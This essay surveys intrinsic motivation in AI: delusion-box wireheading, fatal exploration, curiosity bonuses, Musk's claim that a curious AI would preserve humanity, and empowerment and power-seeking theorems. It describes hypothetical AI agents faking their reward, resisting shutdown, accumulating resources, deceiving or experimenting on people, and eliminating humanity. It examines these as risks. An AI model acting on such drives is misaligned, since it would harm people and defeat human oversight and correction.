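An agent that seeks reward may find it easier to fake the reward than to earn it. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the delusion box, a device for studying this problem. At each step the agent chooses an action and a function d. When the environment sends an observation o, the agent receives d(o) instead. The agent can therefore choose d so that it observes whatever it likes.

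*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) summarizes Ring and Orseau's argument that a reward-seeking agent would end up using the delusion box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it can earn without using the box, where the maximum is 1. The agent can expect at least P if it uses the box and at most rP + (1 − P) if it doesn't. If r is 0.6 and P is 0.75, using the box is worth at least 0.75 and not using it at most 0.70. As the agent explores, it becomes surer that the box exists, so it eventually uses the box. Ring and Orseau argued similarly that an agent with a fixed goal would fake achieving it, and that an agent that wants to predict correctly would feed itself predictable observations. Hibbard comments that these arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs.

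Ring and Orseau also claimed that knowledge seekers would not consistently use the box. Hibbard reports this claim without giving their reasoning. Their knowledge seeker assigns each history a utility equal to the negative of its prior probability. When the hypotheses are deterministic, that probability is the total weight of the hypotheses that still fit the history, so the agent does well by eliminating hypotheses. If it sets the box to show a picture of a galaxy whatever happens, every hypothesis predicts the picture and the agent eliminates none. More generally, because the agent chose d itself, the box can hide differences between observations but cannot add information about the world. The agent may try the box to learn how it works, but after that it has no reason to keep using it.

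This is an advantage over reward seeking, but it doesn't cover every form of self-deception. An entropy seeker that could connect its camera to a random number generator would have its own noisy screen. A physical machine might also tamper with its memory, erasing a fact and learning it again. The formal agents can't do this because they compute their beliefs from their entire history. A reward based on entropy would cancel the gain from relearning if it also counted the rise in uncertainty when the machine forgot. A reward that only measured how far each new observation moved the beliefs would reward the machine every time it relearned the fact.

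Hibbard doesn't adopt knowledge seeking as a solution, because its utility function is too specialized for agents that people build for other purposes. He instead proposes defining an agent's utility in terms of its learned model of the world.

### The danger of trying everything

An agent that avoids deceiving itself can still destroy itself, because some experiments are fatal. Much of reinforcement learning theory rules this out by considering only environments where an agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues dropped that assumption and studied agents that must eventually earn as much reward as possible from their current position in every computable environment.

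Their main theorem also assumes that no policy in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, which they call the No Heaven Assumption. Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to harm itself. They note that staff at mental hospitals know a person can do this even with a pen.

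The proof works because such an agent can never permanently give up on an action. If it has tried something a hundred times without success, some computable world still fits everything it has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the 101st attempt. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it must eventually try again, and the same reasoning then applies to the 102nd attempt. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000.

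The theorem is about reward seekers, so it doesn't prove that a pure knowledge seeker would destroy itself. But a ceiling on the information such an agent can gain may not end its exploration, and so may not protect it. Two of the reward seekers that Cohen and colleagues discuss, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information. Both have a finite amount to gain, yet both go on trying everything. A ceiling doesn't limit the number of experiments, because gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a bit and so on can continue forever without adding up to more than 1 bit.

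A knowledge seeker has one reason for caution, which is that its own destruction would end its learning. This only leads it to avoid dangers it already suspects. It also has reason to protect other things only to the extent that losing them would reduce what it could learn, and whether that would be enough to protect people is a separate question. An agent that weighs risks against a further goal can decide to stop experimenting. AIXI, for example, may conclude that another experiment isn't worth the reward it would give up, which is why it isn't asymptotically optimal.

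Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from letting the mentor act, the more likely it is to defer. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and it defers less and less. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee uses information gain only to decide when to defer, and its safety depends on the mentor avoiding dangerous actions.

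### Curiosity as a bonus in training

In practice, engineers also use curiosity in a limited way, as a training bonus added to the task reward. Their neural networks usually cannot keep track of explicit hypotheses, so a common bonus is the network's prediction error. Rewarding this error resembles entropy seeking and has the same weakness.

Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated what researchers call the noisy-TV problem in their 2018 paper *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They placed a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, which let it produce surprises at will. The agent then learned to reach the goal much more slowly. This is a practical case of the noise trap that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter had addressed in theory five years earlier.

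More recently, researchers have added curiosity bonuses to the training of language models. In 2025 Runpeng Dai and colleagues described Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a method for training models to solve mathematics problems. The model receives its main reward for correct answers. It also receives a bonus for answers to which it assigns low probability, and another when several estimates of its future reward differ. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, Dai and colleagues reported a gain of about three percentage points over the same training without the bonuses.

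A model that maximized only the improbability of its own answers would write gibberish, since random strings of words are about as improbable as text can be. The improbability bonus is useful because the model is also rewarded for correct answers, which discourages gibberish.

The same holds for Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq is more likely to start an exploratory expedition when it expects to learn more from it, and the paper describes it as "distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". As there is less left to learn, it becomes less likely to explore and spends more of its time earning reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that a pure knowledge seeker never has to balance exploring against using what it knows, because it uses its knowledge only to learn more.

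*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that explores without curiosity. It predicts its own future reward directly and acts at random a fixed fraction of the time. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, the agent eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible reward. The proof requires the agent's set of candidate predictors to include the correct one, which is hard to ensure because the correct predictor depends on how the agent behaves. Random exploration is no safer than curiosity, because an agent that never stops acting at random will eventually try every short sequence of actions available to it, including any fatal ones.

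## Would a curious or truth-seeking AI keep humans because they are interesting?

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, launched the AI company xAI in 2023 with the stated purpose of understanding the universe. He has argued ever since that an AI with this purpose would be good for people. Unlike Schmidhuber and Orseau, he offers no formula, and he uses "curious" and "interesting" in their everyday senses. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

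1. An AI that wants to understand the universe values interesting things.
2. Humanity is more interesting than its absence.
3. The AI will therefore preserve humanity.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. An astronomer may find a forest more interesting than bare ground and still clear it to build a telescope. Musk also has to show that people are more interesting than anything else the AI could make from the same matter and energy, and that keeping them alive is the best way to satisfy its interest.

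### Musk's statements from 2023 to 2026

Musk presented the idea in a talk on Twitter on 14 July 2023. He said that humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined, according to Shin's Fortune article *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (2023).

He also had doubts about the alternative, programming morality into an AI. It raises the question of whose morality to use, and he feared that an AI trained to be good might flip into its opposite. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes both worries in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Alexander shares the worry about whose morality to use but sees little evidence for flipping. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler, and he has never seen it start doing so. If flipping were a real danger, a curious AI could also flip, into one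 that prefers moon rocks to people.

Musk gave his fullest version of this argument in 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint, with John Collison and Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that understanding requires intelligence, so the AI would want to spread intelligence through the universe, including human intelligence, and to see where humanity goes. He called these outcomes probabilities, not certainties, and said humans would not control an AI vastly more intelligent than themselves. He repeated the main claim in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), where he predicted "an age of amazing abundance".

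In an October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk said that a curious AI would support humanity to see what humanity became, according to a Chinese translation, TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*. Asked later whether AI would take charge of everything, he said that it probably wouldn't care about people at all, and compared them to chimpanzees left alone in their habitat. He may only have meant that an AI wouldn't bother to give people orders. Still, an AI that doesn't care about people is hard to reconcile with one that supports them out of curiosity. He also joked, "I hope AI is nice to us," according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*.

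A December 2026 remark by Musk counts against his second premise. According to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), a Russian account of his interview with Tablet magazine, he said humans might be too primitive to interest more advanced forms of life. He offered this as one possible reason aliens had not made contact, along with the possibility that civilizations may exist at different times. If advanced aliens could find people dull, so could an advanced AI. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) reports that in the same interview he suggested a different goal for AI, maximizing humanity's total freedom of action.

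### More interesting than what?

Patel accepted that people are more interesting than rocks, but asked why an AI wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would give the AI only a few more robots, much like those it already had, and would lose the information humanity contains.

Part of Musk's reply is that an AI would lose little by leaving Earth alone. He estimates that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI that could collect all of the Sun's energy would give up one part in two billion. Humanity would only have to be more interesting to the AI than that tiny addition to the energy it already had.

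But Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different varieties of robot instead of identical ones, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection (thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*). So if an AI values variety, humans have to compete with the most interesting thing it could replace them with, such as a civilization of new kinds of minds.

An AI with a whole galaxy to use could build such a civilization elsewhere and keep humanity too. After a million artificial societies, one more might add less than the human society they all came from. This gives the AI some reason to keep humans, but a much weaker one while it is confined to Earth, where people take up land and energy that it could use to expand. The argument also doesn't show that the AI would keep eight billion people, or treat them well.

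Musk also argues that spreading intelligence means spreading human intelligence, but he expects human intelligence to fall below 1 percent of the total. He asked Patel to imagine a million times more artificial intelligence than biological. In that scenario, human researchers would add about one part in a million to the thinking available.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free humans are an inefficient use of resources for producing truths (*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). The best answer is that the AI might still keep humans if doing so used almost none of its resources. Musk could add that human minds differ from artificial ones and might notice things that they miss. That would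 be a reason to keep some unusual minds, whether or not they were human.

Patel also observed that humans try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that people have created protected areas for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. Curiosity explains only part of that choice, since many people also care what happens to the animals. Some scientists who were curious about chimpanzees kept them in laboratories.

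### Living people, samples and simulations

An AI that wanted to study humanity might need far fewer people than there are. A random sample of a million is enough to estimate the share of people who hold some opinion to within about 0.1 percentage points. Studying all 8 billion would only remove that small remaining error.

A curious AI might not need living people for long. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand, learn the basic principles and then run simulations. If detailed simulations took too much computing power, it could use crude ones, like the citizens in the game SimCity, who have little more than traffic preferences. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals and eventually take Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

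One reply is that nobody can rerun human history. A simulation contains only what its builder put in, and small errors about people could grow into large errors about the societies they form. The AI has to compare a simulation with real people to find out whether it is right. This is a good reason to keep a real population for as long as the simulations might be wrong, though a few closely watched towns might be enough.

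Another reply is that an AI has a reason to keep humans even if it doesn't find them interesting today, because destroying a source of data is irreversible. Suppose an AI sees a 1 percent chance that it will someday have a question only humans can answer, and values the answer 1,000 times as much as the resources needed to keep them. The expected value of keeping humans is then ten times the value of those resources.

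But the AI could guard against that loss with fewer resources. A seed bank preserves a plant species without growing any plants, and an AI with advanced technology might similarly store brain scans and frozen embryos. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason not to destroy every trace of humanity, but a weaker reason to let people go on living.

### When little remains to be learned

Schmidhuber's agent and the information seeker both lose interest in a subject once they have learned what they can about it. Alexander points out that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to other experiments, including some that drowned the rats. He suggests that after a thousand years of studying happy humans, an AI might find a society of intelligent lizard-people more appealing.

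Musk reasons similarly about the idea that the universe is a simulation. He told Isaacson that anyone running such simulations would cut off the boring ones, so the most important thing is "just don't be boring" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*). If a curious AI treated people the same way, their survival would depend on holding its interest.

Defenders of the argument can answer that societies keep producing surprises, but whether these would keep an AI interested depends on what kind they are. An AI might know the odds of every life a child could lead without being able to predict which one it will be. An AI that seeks information would then have no more reason to watch the child than to watch a noisy screen, and one that seeks entropy would probably prefer the screen. Alexander similarly worries that an AI drawn to complexity might replace humans with random noise.

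The reply works better if it refers to new patterns. Someone who understood everything about Europe in 1400 would still have had to learn about calculus, stock exchanges and photography. A society that keeps inventing things could hold an observer's interest for a very long time. How long depends on how far ahead the observer can predict, and Musk expects AI to be vastly more intelligent than people. A society of AIs would probably also produce new patterns faster than a human one.

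An AI might even prefer a world with less to understand. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Alexander similarly imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and empties it so that nothing is left to be unsure about.

This objection applies to an AI whose goal is to have as few open questions as possible, but not to a formal information seeker. Such an agent would learn almost nothing from the destruction, because it could predict the result, and it would never find out how humanity would have developed. A careful definition of curiosity could therefore avoid this particular outcome, but Musk hasn't given one.

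### Watching people or experimenting on them

An AI that never lost interest in humans would still have reason to interfere with them. Suppose it knows that lonely people in a town sleep badly, and it gives equal odds to two explanations: loneliness disturbs their sleep, or bad sleep makes them withdraw from others. If both explanations predict the same records, the AI could watch the town for a century without learning which is right. Keeping a random half of the town awake for a few weeks could settle the question, which would give the AI 1 bit of information.

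For many questions about people, the most informative experiments may be the cruelest. Alexander suggests that an AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them to see how they react.

The best reply is that experimenting on people would destroy information. There is only one human history that no AI has arranged, and once an AI starts rearranging it, nobody can find out how it would have continued. A curious AI might therefore leave people alone, as anthropologists try not to disturb the communities they study. It could leave some people alone and experiment on others, but with each experiment it would permanently lose the chance to see what would have happened otherwise.

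This reply conflicts with what Musk hopes for. An AI that wanted to see the undisturbed course of history wouldn't end a war, cure a disease or provide an age of abundance, because these would also disturb it. If the AI did intervene to help, it would already have given up the undisturbed record, and curiosity would then give it no reason to choose helpful interventions over harmful ones.

### Honesty and truth as a final goal

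Musk usually mentions curiosity and truth-seeking together, but truth-seeking can mean two very different things, being honest and trying to discover the truth. A chatbot is honest if it doesn't assert things it takes to be false, even if it has no goal of finding things out. For an AI whose final goal is to discover the truth, lying might help. Medical researchers often learn more from a drug trial when patients don't know who received the real drug, and an AI experimenting on a town would likewise learn more if the residents didn't know about the experiment.

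Musk's warnings about dishonest AI are mostly about chatbots and other systems that follow instructions. On Cheeky Pint he cited HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his telling, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from learning about it, so it decided to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie. That may be good advice, but it doesn't show that an AI that never lies would want people to live.

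Patel also pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had to seek the truth about physics, but their discoveries served those regimes. Musk answered that the physicists couldn't escape those systems, and that an engineer who gets the physics wrong builds a rocket that blows up. He expects future AIs to learn by testing their designs against reality, where deception doesn't work. Patel objected that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so they are poor evidence that an AI values truth for its own sake.

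Musk's aims for Grok, xAI's chatbot, are mostly about its answers. He wants it to say what is correct rather than what is politically correct, to start from axioms close to the truth, and to avoid contradictions. One of xAI's instructions to Grok, quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. This rule for answering users doesn't give Grok the final goal of understanding the universe.

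Under that instruction, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk later said Grok had been too eager to please and be manipulated. Yudkowsky and Soares use the episode to argue that developers don't know how to give an AI exact desires, and that training an AI to seek truth won't make it care about truth. The episode is good evidence that a short instruction can have unwanted effects, but weaker evidence about training, because xAI put the instruction in text that Grok received before each user's message.

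Alexander argues that training an AI to be curious could fail too, because many different goals would produce the same behavior. An AI rewarded for acting curious might learn to explore ruins in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune, yet be curious only about things that already exist. It might later stop people from having children because children would make the world more complicated. He would rather build an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people.

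Musk doesn't rely on curiosity alone either. He told Patel that he would remind Grok that humanity is its "daddy" and that it should expand human consciousness. An AI that accepted this might protect people even after it lost interest in them, but only because it had been given a second goal.

He defends the plan mainly as better than not trying, and told The Economist that he couldn't stop the progress of AI even if he wanted to. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the choice between this plan and not trying, and argues that people can call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI.

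## Empowerment: rewarding an agent's control over its future

An agent whose final goal is empowerment values control over the world for its own sake, even if the agent has nothing left to learn and never uses that control, whereas a curious agent values control only where it helps the agent learn.

### How the measure works

Suppose an agent takes n actions in a row and then reads its sensors. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, another paper from 2005, define the agent's n-step empowerment as

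E = max I(Aⁿ; S),

where Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last one, and I is the mutual information between them in bits. The maximum runs over all the ways of dividing probability among the possible sequences. Only those probabilities vary. How likely each reading is after each sequence depends on the world and stays fixed, as *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) points out.

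Random effects don't count. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the mutual information into two terms:

mutual information = variety of outcomes − unpredictability of the outcome once the action is known.

If a panel has eight buttons and pressing any of them lights one of eight lamps at random, the outcome has 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which button the agent pressed removes none of that uncertainty, so the agent's empowerment is zero. If each button always lights its own lamp, knowing the button removes all the uncertainty, and the agent has 3 bits of empowerment. The noisy screen that traps an entropy seeker therefore gives an empowerment maximizer no reward. A remote control for the screen would give it some, as long as the agent could tell the channels apart.

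*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) stresses that empowerment reflects intentional control, not chance, and that it includes actions the agent may never take. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore seeks situations where it could do a lot.

### An example on a grid

Suppose an agent on a 5 × 5 grid senses its own position. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stay put, and walking into the edge leaves it where it is. Because nothing is random, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

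| Steps | Cells in reach from the center | Empowerment at the center | Cells in reach from a corner | Empowerment in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 4 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 15 | 3.91 bits |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 25 | 4.64 bits |

The two-step figure for the center shows why the definition includes a maximum. Of the 25 sequences of two moves, five bring the agent back to where it started. If the agent picked sequences at random, it would end up at the start too often, and its actions would carry 3.54 bits. To reach 3.70 bits, it has to choose sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely.

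The number of steps matters just as much. With a horizon of one, two or four steps, the agent prefers the center to a corner. With eight steps it can reach any cell from any other, so every position is equally good and it has no reason to move.

Klyubin and colleagues calculated an agent's empowerment over five steps on an infinite grid, with and without a box. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells from any starting point, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A box that can't be moved blocks some paths, which slightly lowers empowerment near it. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment near it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can control the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent has no sensor for the box, being able to push it doesn't increase empowerment.

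Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment in a 10 × 10 maze was roughly highest where the average walk to other cells was shortest. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) formalizes this link between empowerment and how central a position is.

### What agents have done without a task

A pendulum hanging at rest barely responds to a weak motor. When it stands upright, gravity amplifies a small push in any direction, so the same motor can bring about many more futures. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), an agent rewarded only for empowerment learned to swing a pendulum up reliably. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) reports a similar result for a pole on a moving cart, which the agent learned to balance about as well as agents rewarded for keeping it upright.

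These results are less general than they look, because in each case the position that gave the agent the most options was also the one the engineers wanted. The same agent would be useless if they wanted the pole laid safely on the ground.

The tasks were small partly because calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation. With five possible moves, there are nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. Early work therefore kept to small worlds whose rules the agent already knew. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) extended the method to continuous states and to rules that the agent learns, but still treated the actions as a short list of choices. In *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt still named the amount of computation as the limiting factor.

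Most later methods estimate empowerment instead of calculating it exactly. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to predict an agent's actions from the state it ended up in. If the network can identify which of eight equally likely action sequences was taken without error, the final state must contain 3 bits of information about the actions. A less accurate network gives an estimate that is too low, so the method yields a lower bound.

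In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed sequences with skills, which are ways of behaving that respond to events along the way. One policy learns as many distinguishable skills as it can from a given position, which gives an estimate of that position's empowerment. Another policy then learns to seek positions with high estimates.

The agent trained in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with no reward from the game itself. It gathered wood and saplings, made tools, and dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training it also built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables. After a billion steps of training it unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agents driven by exploration alone. An agent rewarded only for staying alive never learned the more complex crafting.

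This is the best evidence so far that empowerment leads to resource gathering and self-preservation in a fairly rich world. But Ji and colleagues had to decide what the agent would be rewarded for controlling, and they chose its inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over health includes the ability to lower it, so the agent would have been rewarded for learning to hurt itself.

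The choice of measurements had a large effect in their other experiments too. A simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. The robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there when empowerment covered all 42 measurements of the robot and the ball, but it went to the ball when empowerment covered only the ball's position. One version of the method also earned high scores from tiny, meaningless movements when it had many measurements. The formula was the same in each case, and much of what made the behavior look sensible came from the people who selected the measurements.

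### Control as the whole goal

A game limits how much an agent can own, but a very capable agent in the real world would face no such limit. If empowerment were its final goal, it would have reason to keep acquiring things indefinitely.

One working switch gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment, two independent switches give 2 bits, and a million give a million bits. The last switch adds as much empowerment as the first, so more resources never stop being useful. But the agent can't control more than its actions can specify or its sensors can register. With five possible moves, it gains at most 2.32 bits per step. It would therefore also seek more limbs, machines and sensors, and try to make them all work faster.

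Other agents reduce an agent's control whenever they interfere unpredictably. If the agent sets ten switches, and somebody else has a 50% chance of resetting each one to a random position before the agent checks it, each switch will be as the agent left it only three-quarters of the time. Each switch then contributes about 0.19 bits of empowerment instead of 1. The agent's total falls from 10 bits to about 1.9, which gives it a strong reason to stop the other person. It would also resist being switched off. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, which makes empowerment zero.

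People could be useful to such an agent as well as a nuisance. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, points out that much of an agent's control depends on other people, so it has reason to seek status and influence. This is a good argument that the agent would cooperate while it depends on people, but the argument weakens as machines become able to do the same work more predictably. The agent would also favor people who do as it wishes, because those who make up their own minds are a source of noise to it.

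The agent would have little reason to use the control it gathered. An empowerment-seeking chess player whose whole world was the game would avoid checkmating its opponent, because no moves remain after the game ends. Ji and colleagues describe their agents as building up empowerment with one policy and using it with the other. The policy that seeks empowerment drives the robot to the ball. The kicking comes from the skills, which the method uses to measure what the robot could do from there.

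An empowerment maximizer might not do anything people would recognize as gaining power. Cannell notes that an agent in a text-based world could get nearly maximal empowerment from a command that echoes its output back as input, and that a mirror does something similar for a robot. He suggests measuring the agent's effect on the state of the world instead of on its sensors. That rules out the echo, but not a large computer memory, which is part of the world. The power to choose between war and peace provides 1 bit of empowerment, while a one-terabyte disk that the agent can rewrite provides up to 8 trillion bits if the horizon leaves enough time to write to it.

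The designer could remove the disk from the calculation by counting only important differences, as Ji and colleagues did with the inventory. But the designer would then have to say which differences are important, and avoiding that task was one of the main attractions of the formula.

Cannell raises a further problem with counting everything an agent could possibly do. Some sequence of keystrokes would give any internet user control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The formula counts that money as already within reach, although nobody could find that sequence. A usable version has to count only the actions the agent could work out, so it needs a model of the agent's abilities.

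### Power as a means to other goals

Many agents would seek power even if they didn't value it for its own sake. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known formal argument for this. It defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average across a range of possible goals.

Suppose each place where the agent could settle permanently has a value drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the agent can reach only one place, it gets a value of 1/2 on average. If it can choose the better of two places, the average rises to 2/3, and with three places it rises to 3/4.

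The main argument relies on symmetry. Suppose the right branch of a fork contains a copy of everything on the left branch, plus some extra destinations. Swapping the rewards of matching places turns any goal that favors the left branch into one that favors the right. The right branch is therefore best for at least half of the goals in each family related by these swaps.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown. An agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future might be able to settle in any of 1,000 states, one of which is being switched off. If its rewards are drawn at random, shutdown is best for only one goal in 1,000. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents concerned with the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

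These theorems concern perfectly optimal agents in finite, fully observable worlds, and Turner and colleagues say the theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The results also depend on how one counts goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) calls the assumed distribution over goals "the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems". Developers don't pick goals at random, and a carefully chosen goal might be among the minority that favor shutdown when people ask for it.

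That objection doesn't help if empowerment is the final goal, because the agent's only goal then favors power by definition. An agent that seeks power as a means will also pass it up when pursuing it would interfere with the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move keeps three destinations open and another leads more directly to two of them. With randomly drawn rewards, the best destination is one of those two in two cases out of three, so the more direct move is usually right even though it gives the agent less power. An empowerment maximizer would keep all three open.

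The two kinds of agent also differ in how much they gain from more power. With 1,000 destinations, the best one is worth about 0.999 on average, and another 1,000 add only 0.0005. For an empowerment maximizer, doubling the number of destinations always adds 1 bit. This contrast depends on the goal, because an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would also keep finding uses for more resources.

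Turner and colleagues argue that their measure captures control better than empowerment does. In some worlds, empowerment never settles on a long-run value because it depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. It can also miss an agent's control over its path. Suppose one traveler can choose tonight's and tomorrow's hotels separately, while another traveler's choice for tonight also fixes tomorrow's. If both have the same hotels available each night, they have equal empowerment at every horizon, although the first traveler has more control. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the effect of actions on the whole path, instead of on one later moment, might fix this.

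### Whether human drives come from empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment partly to explain how living things behave. In *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani call this the behavioral empowerment hypothesis. Its strong version holds that organisms compute their empowerment, while its weak version holds that they only behave as if they did, or use some suitable approximation.

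The weak version is plausible but hard to test. Eating, staying healthy and escaping predators all preserve an animal's options, but they also help it leave offspring, which natural selection would favor anyway. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases where they make different predictions, such as Pacific salmon, which swim upriver, spawn and die, giving up all their options to reproduce.

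Cannell argues that empowerment explains the human drives for power, knowledge, status and even fun, but that sexual attraction and love for family and allies need a separate explanation. He estimates that reproduction comes about 100 billion neural clock cycles after birth, counting 100 cycles per second for 32 years. No brain could plan that far ahead in detail, so he argues that evolution instilled a nearer goal, empowerment, that would serve almost any later one.

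Cannell cites a 2020 study by Matusch, Ba and Hafner as evidence about play. He says it shows that empowerment and related measures explain human behavior in games better than the games' own rewards do. This suggests that people play for more than points. The finding doesn't single out empowerment, because the related measures also did well, and a player who tries everything out of curiosity may behave much like one who is seeking more options.

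The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote in a comment on Cannell's post that the claim could mean two things. People might be born wanting empowerment and then learn that status and fun help them get it. Or they might be born wanting status and fun, because those wants tended to empower their ancestors. Byrnes accepts the second and rejects the first. He argues that people and animals do things out of curiosity or for fun long before they could know that these things will be useful. He does think that people learn to want some things, such as money, because they find out from experience what they can get with them.

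Cannell answered that evolution found various approximations to empowerment, and that people act as if they were maximizing empowerment itself. He had never meant that people learn a concept of empowerment and then pursue it. This brings his view much closer to Byrnes's, but they still disagree about how many drives are innate. Cannell thinks children pick up the desire for status while learning to control their surroundings, including their parents, whereas Byrnes thinks they are born with it. Byrnes also points out that newborn bats flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Cannell replies that an agent trying to gain control of a bat's body would flap, while one in a human body would flail, as babies do.

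Even if Cannell is right about where these drives came from, that doesn't show that people value empowerment itself. Byrnes argues that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. Someone who spends an evening dancing with friends may gain allies and stay fit. But if they learned that an evening of paperwork would give them more options, they would usually still want to dance, whereas an agent that pursued empowerment exactly would choose the paperwork.

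## Empowering humans instead of the agent itself

Under proposals for human empowerment, an AI acts to increase a measure of people's control over the future, without learning what anyone wants. The aim is an AI that keeps options open, such as dancing and doing paperwork, and leaves the choice to people, whatever they prefer.

Suppose a person in a locked building can reach four places, which gives them 2 bits of empowerment over their own position. If a robot opens a door to twelve more places, they have 4 bits, and the robot has helped whether the person wanted the kitchen or the garden. But help counts only if it depends on what the person does. A robot that obeys any of eight commands adds up to 3 bits, while one that brings coffee every morning regardless of what anyone says adds nothing.

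In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, one of the three researchers who introduced empowerment in 2005, proposed that it could replace Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Those fictional laws tell robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves. A robot can't follow the first law without knowing what harm is, but it can calculate empowerment, which is a channel capacity, from a model of what actions lead to. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) notes that Salge and Polani discussed the case of a single human.

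Cannell's essay on empowerment argues more broadly that nearly any long-term plan goes better with more options, so an AI that gives people options serves their plans without needing a detailed model of their values. Cannell concedes that this covers only the long-term part of what people want, so an AI would still have to learn what they enjoy in the present.

The main alternative is an AI that tries to infer a person's goals from their behavior. Heitzig and Potham object that goals change and that the same behavior can fit many different goals. An AI that infers the wrong goal may pursue something the person never wanted, while one that widens the person's options can't make that mistake.

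### Experiments with assistants

Early experiments used simple grid worlds and games. Channel capacity is hard to compute, so in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues let the simulated person move at random and based their measure on the variance of the final states instead. Variance is only a rough guide to the number of options, since someone who can stop at any of ten places a meter apart has a variance of 8.25, while someone who can reach only the two end places has 20.25.

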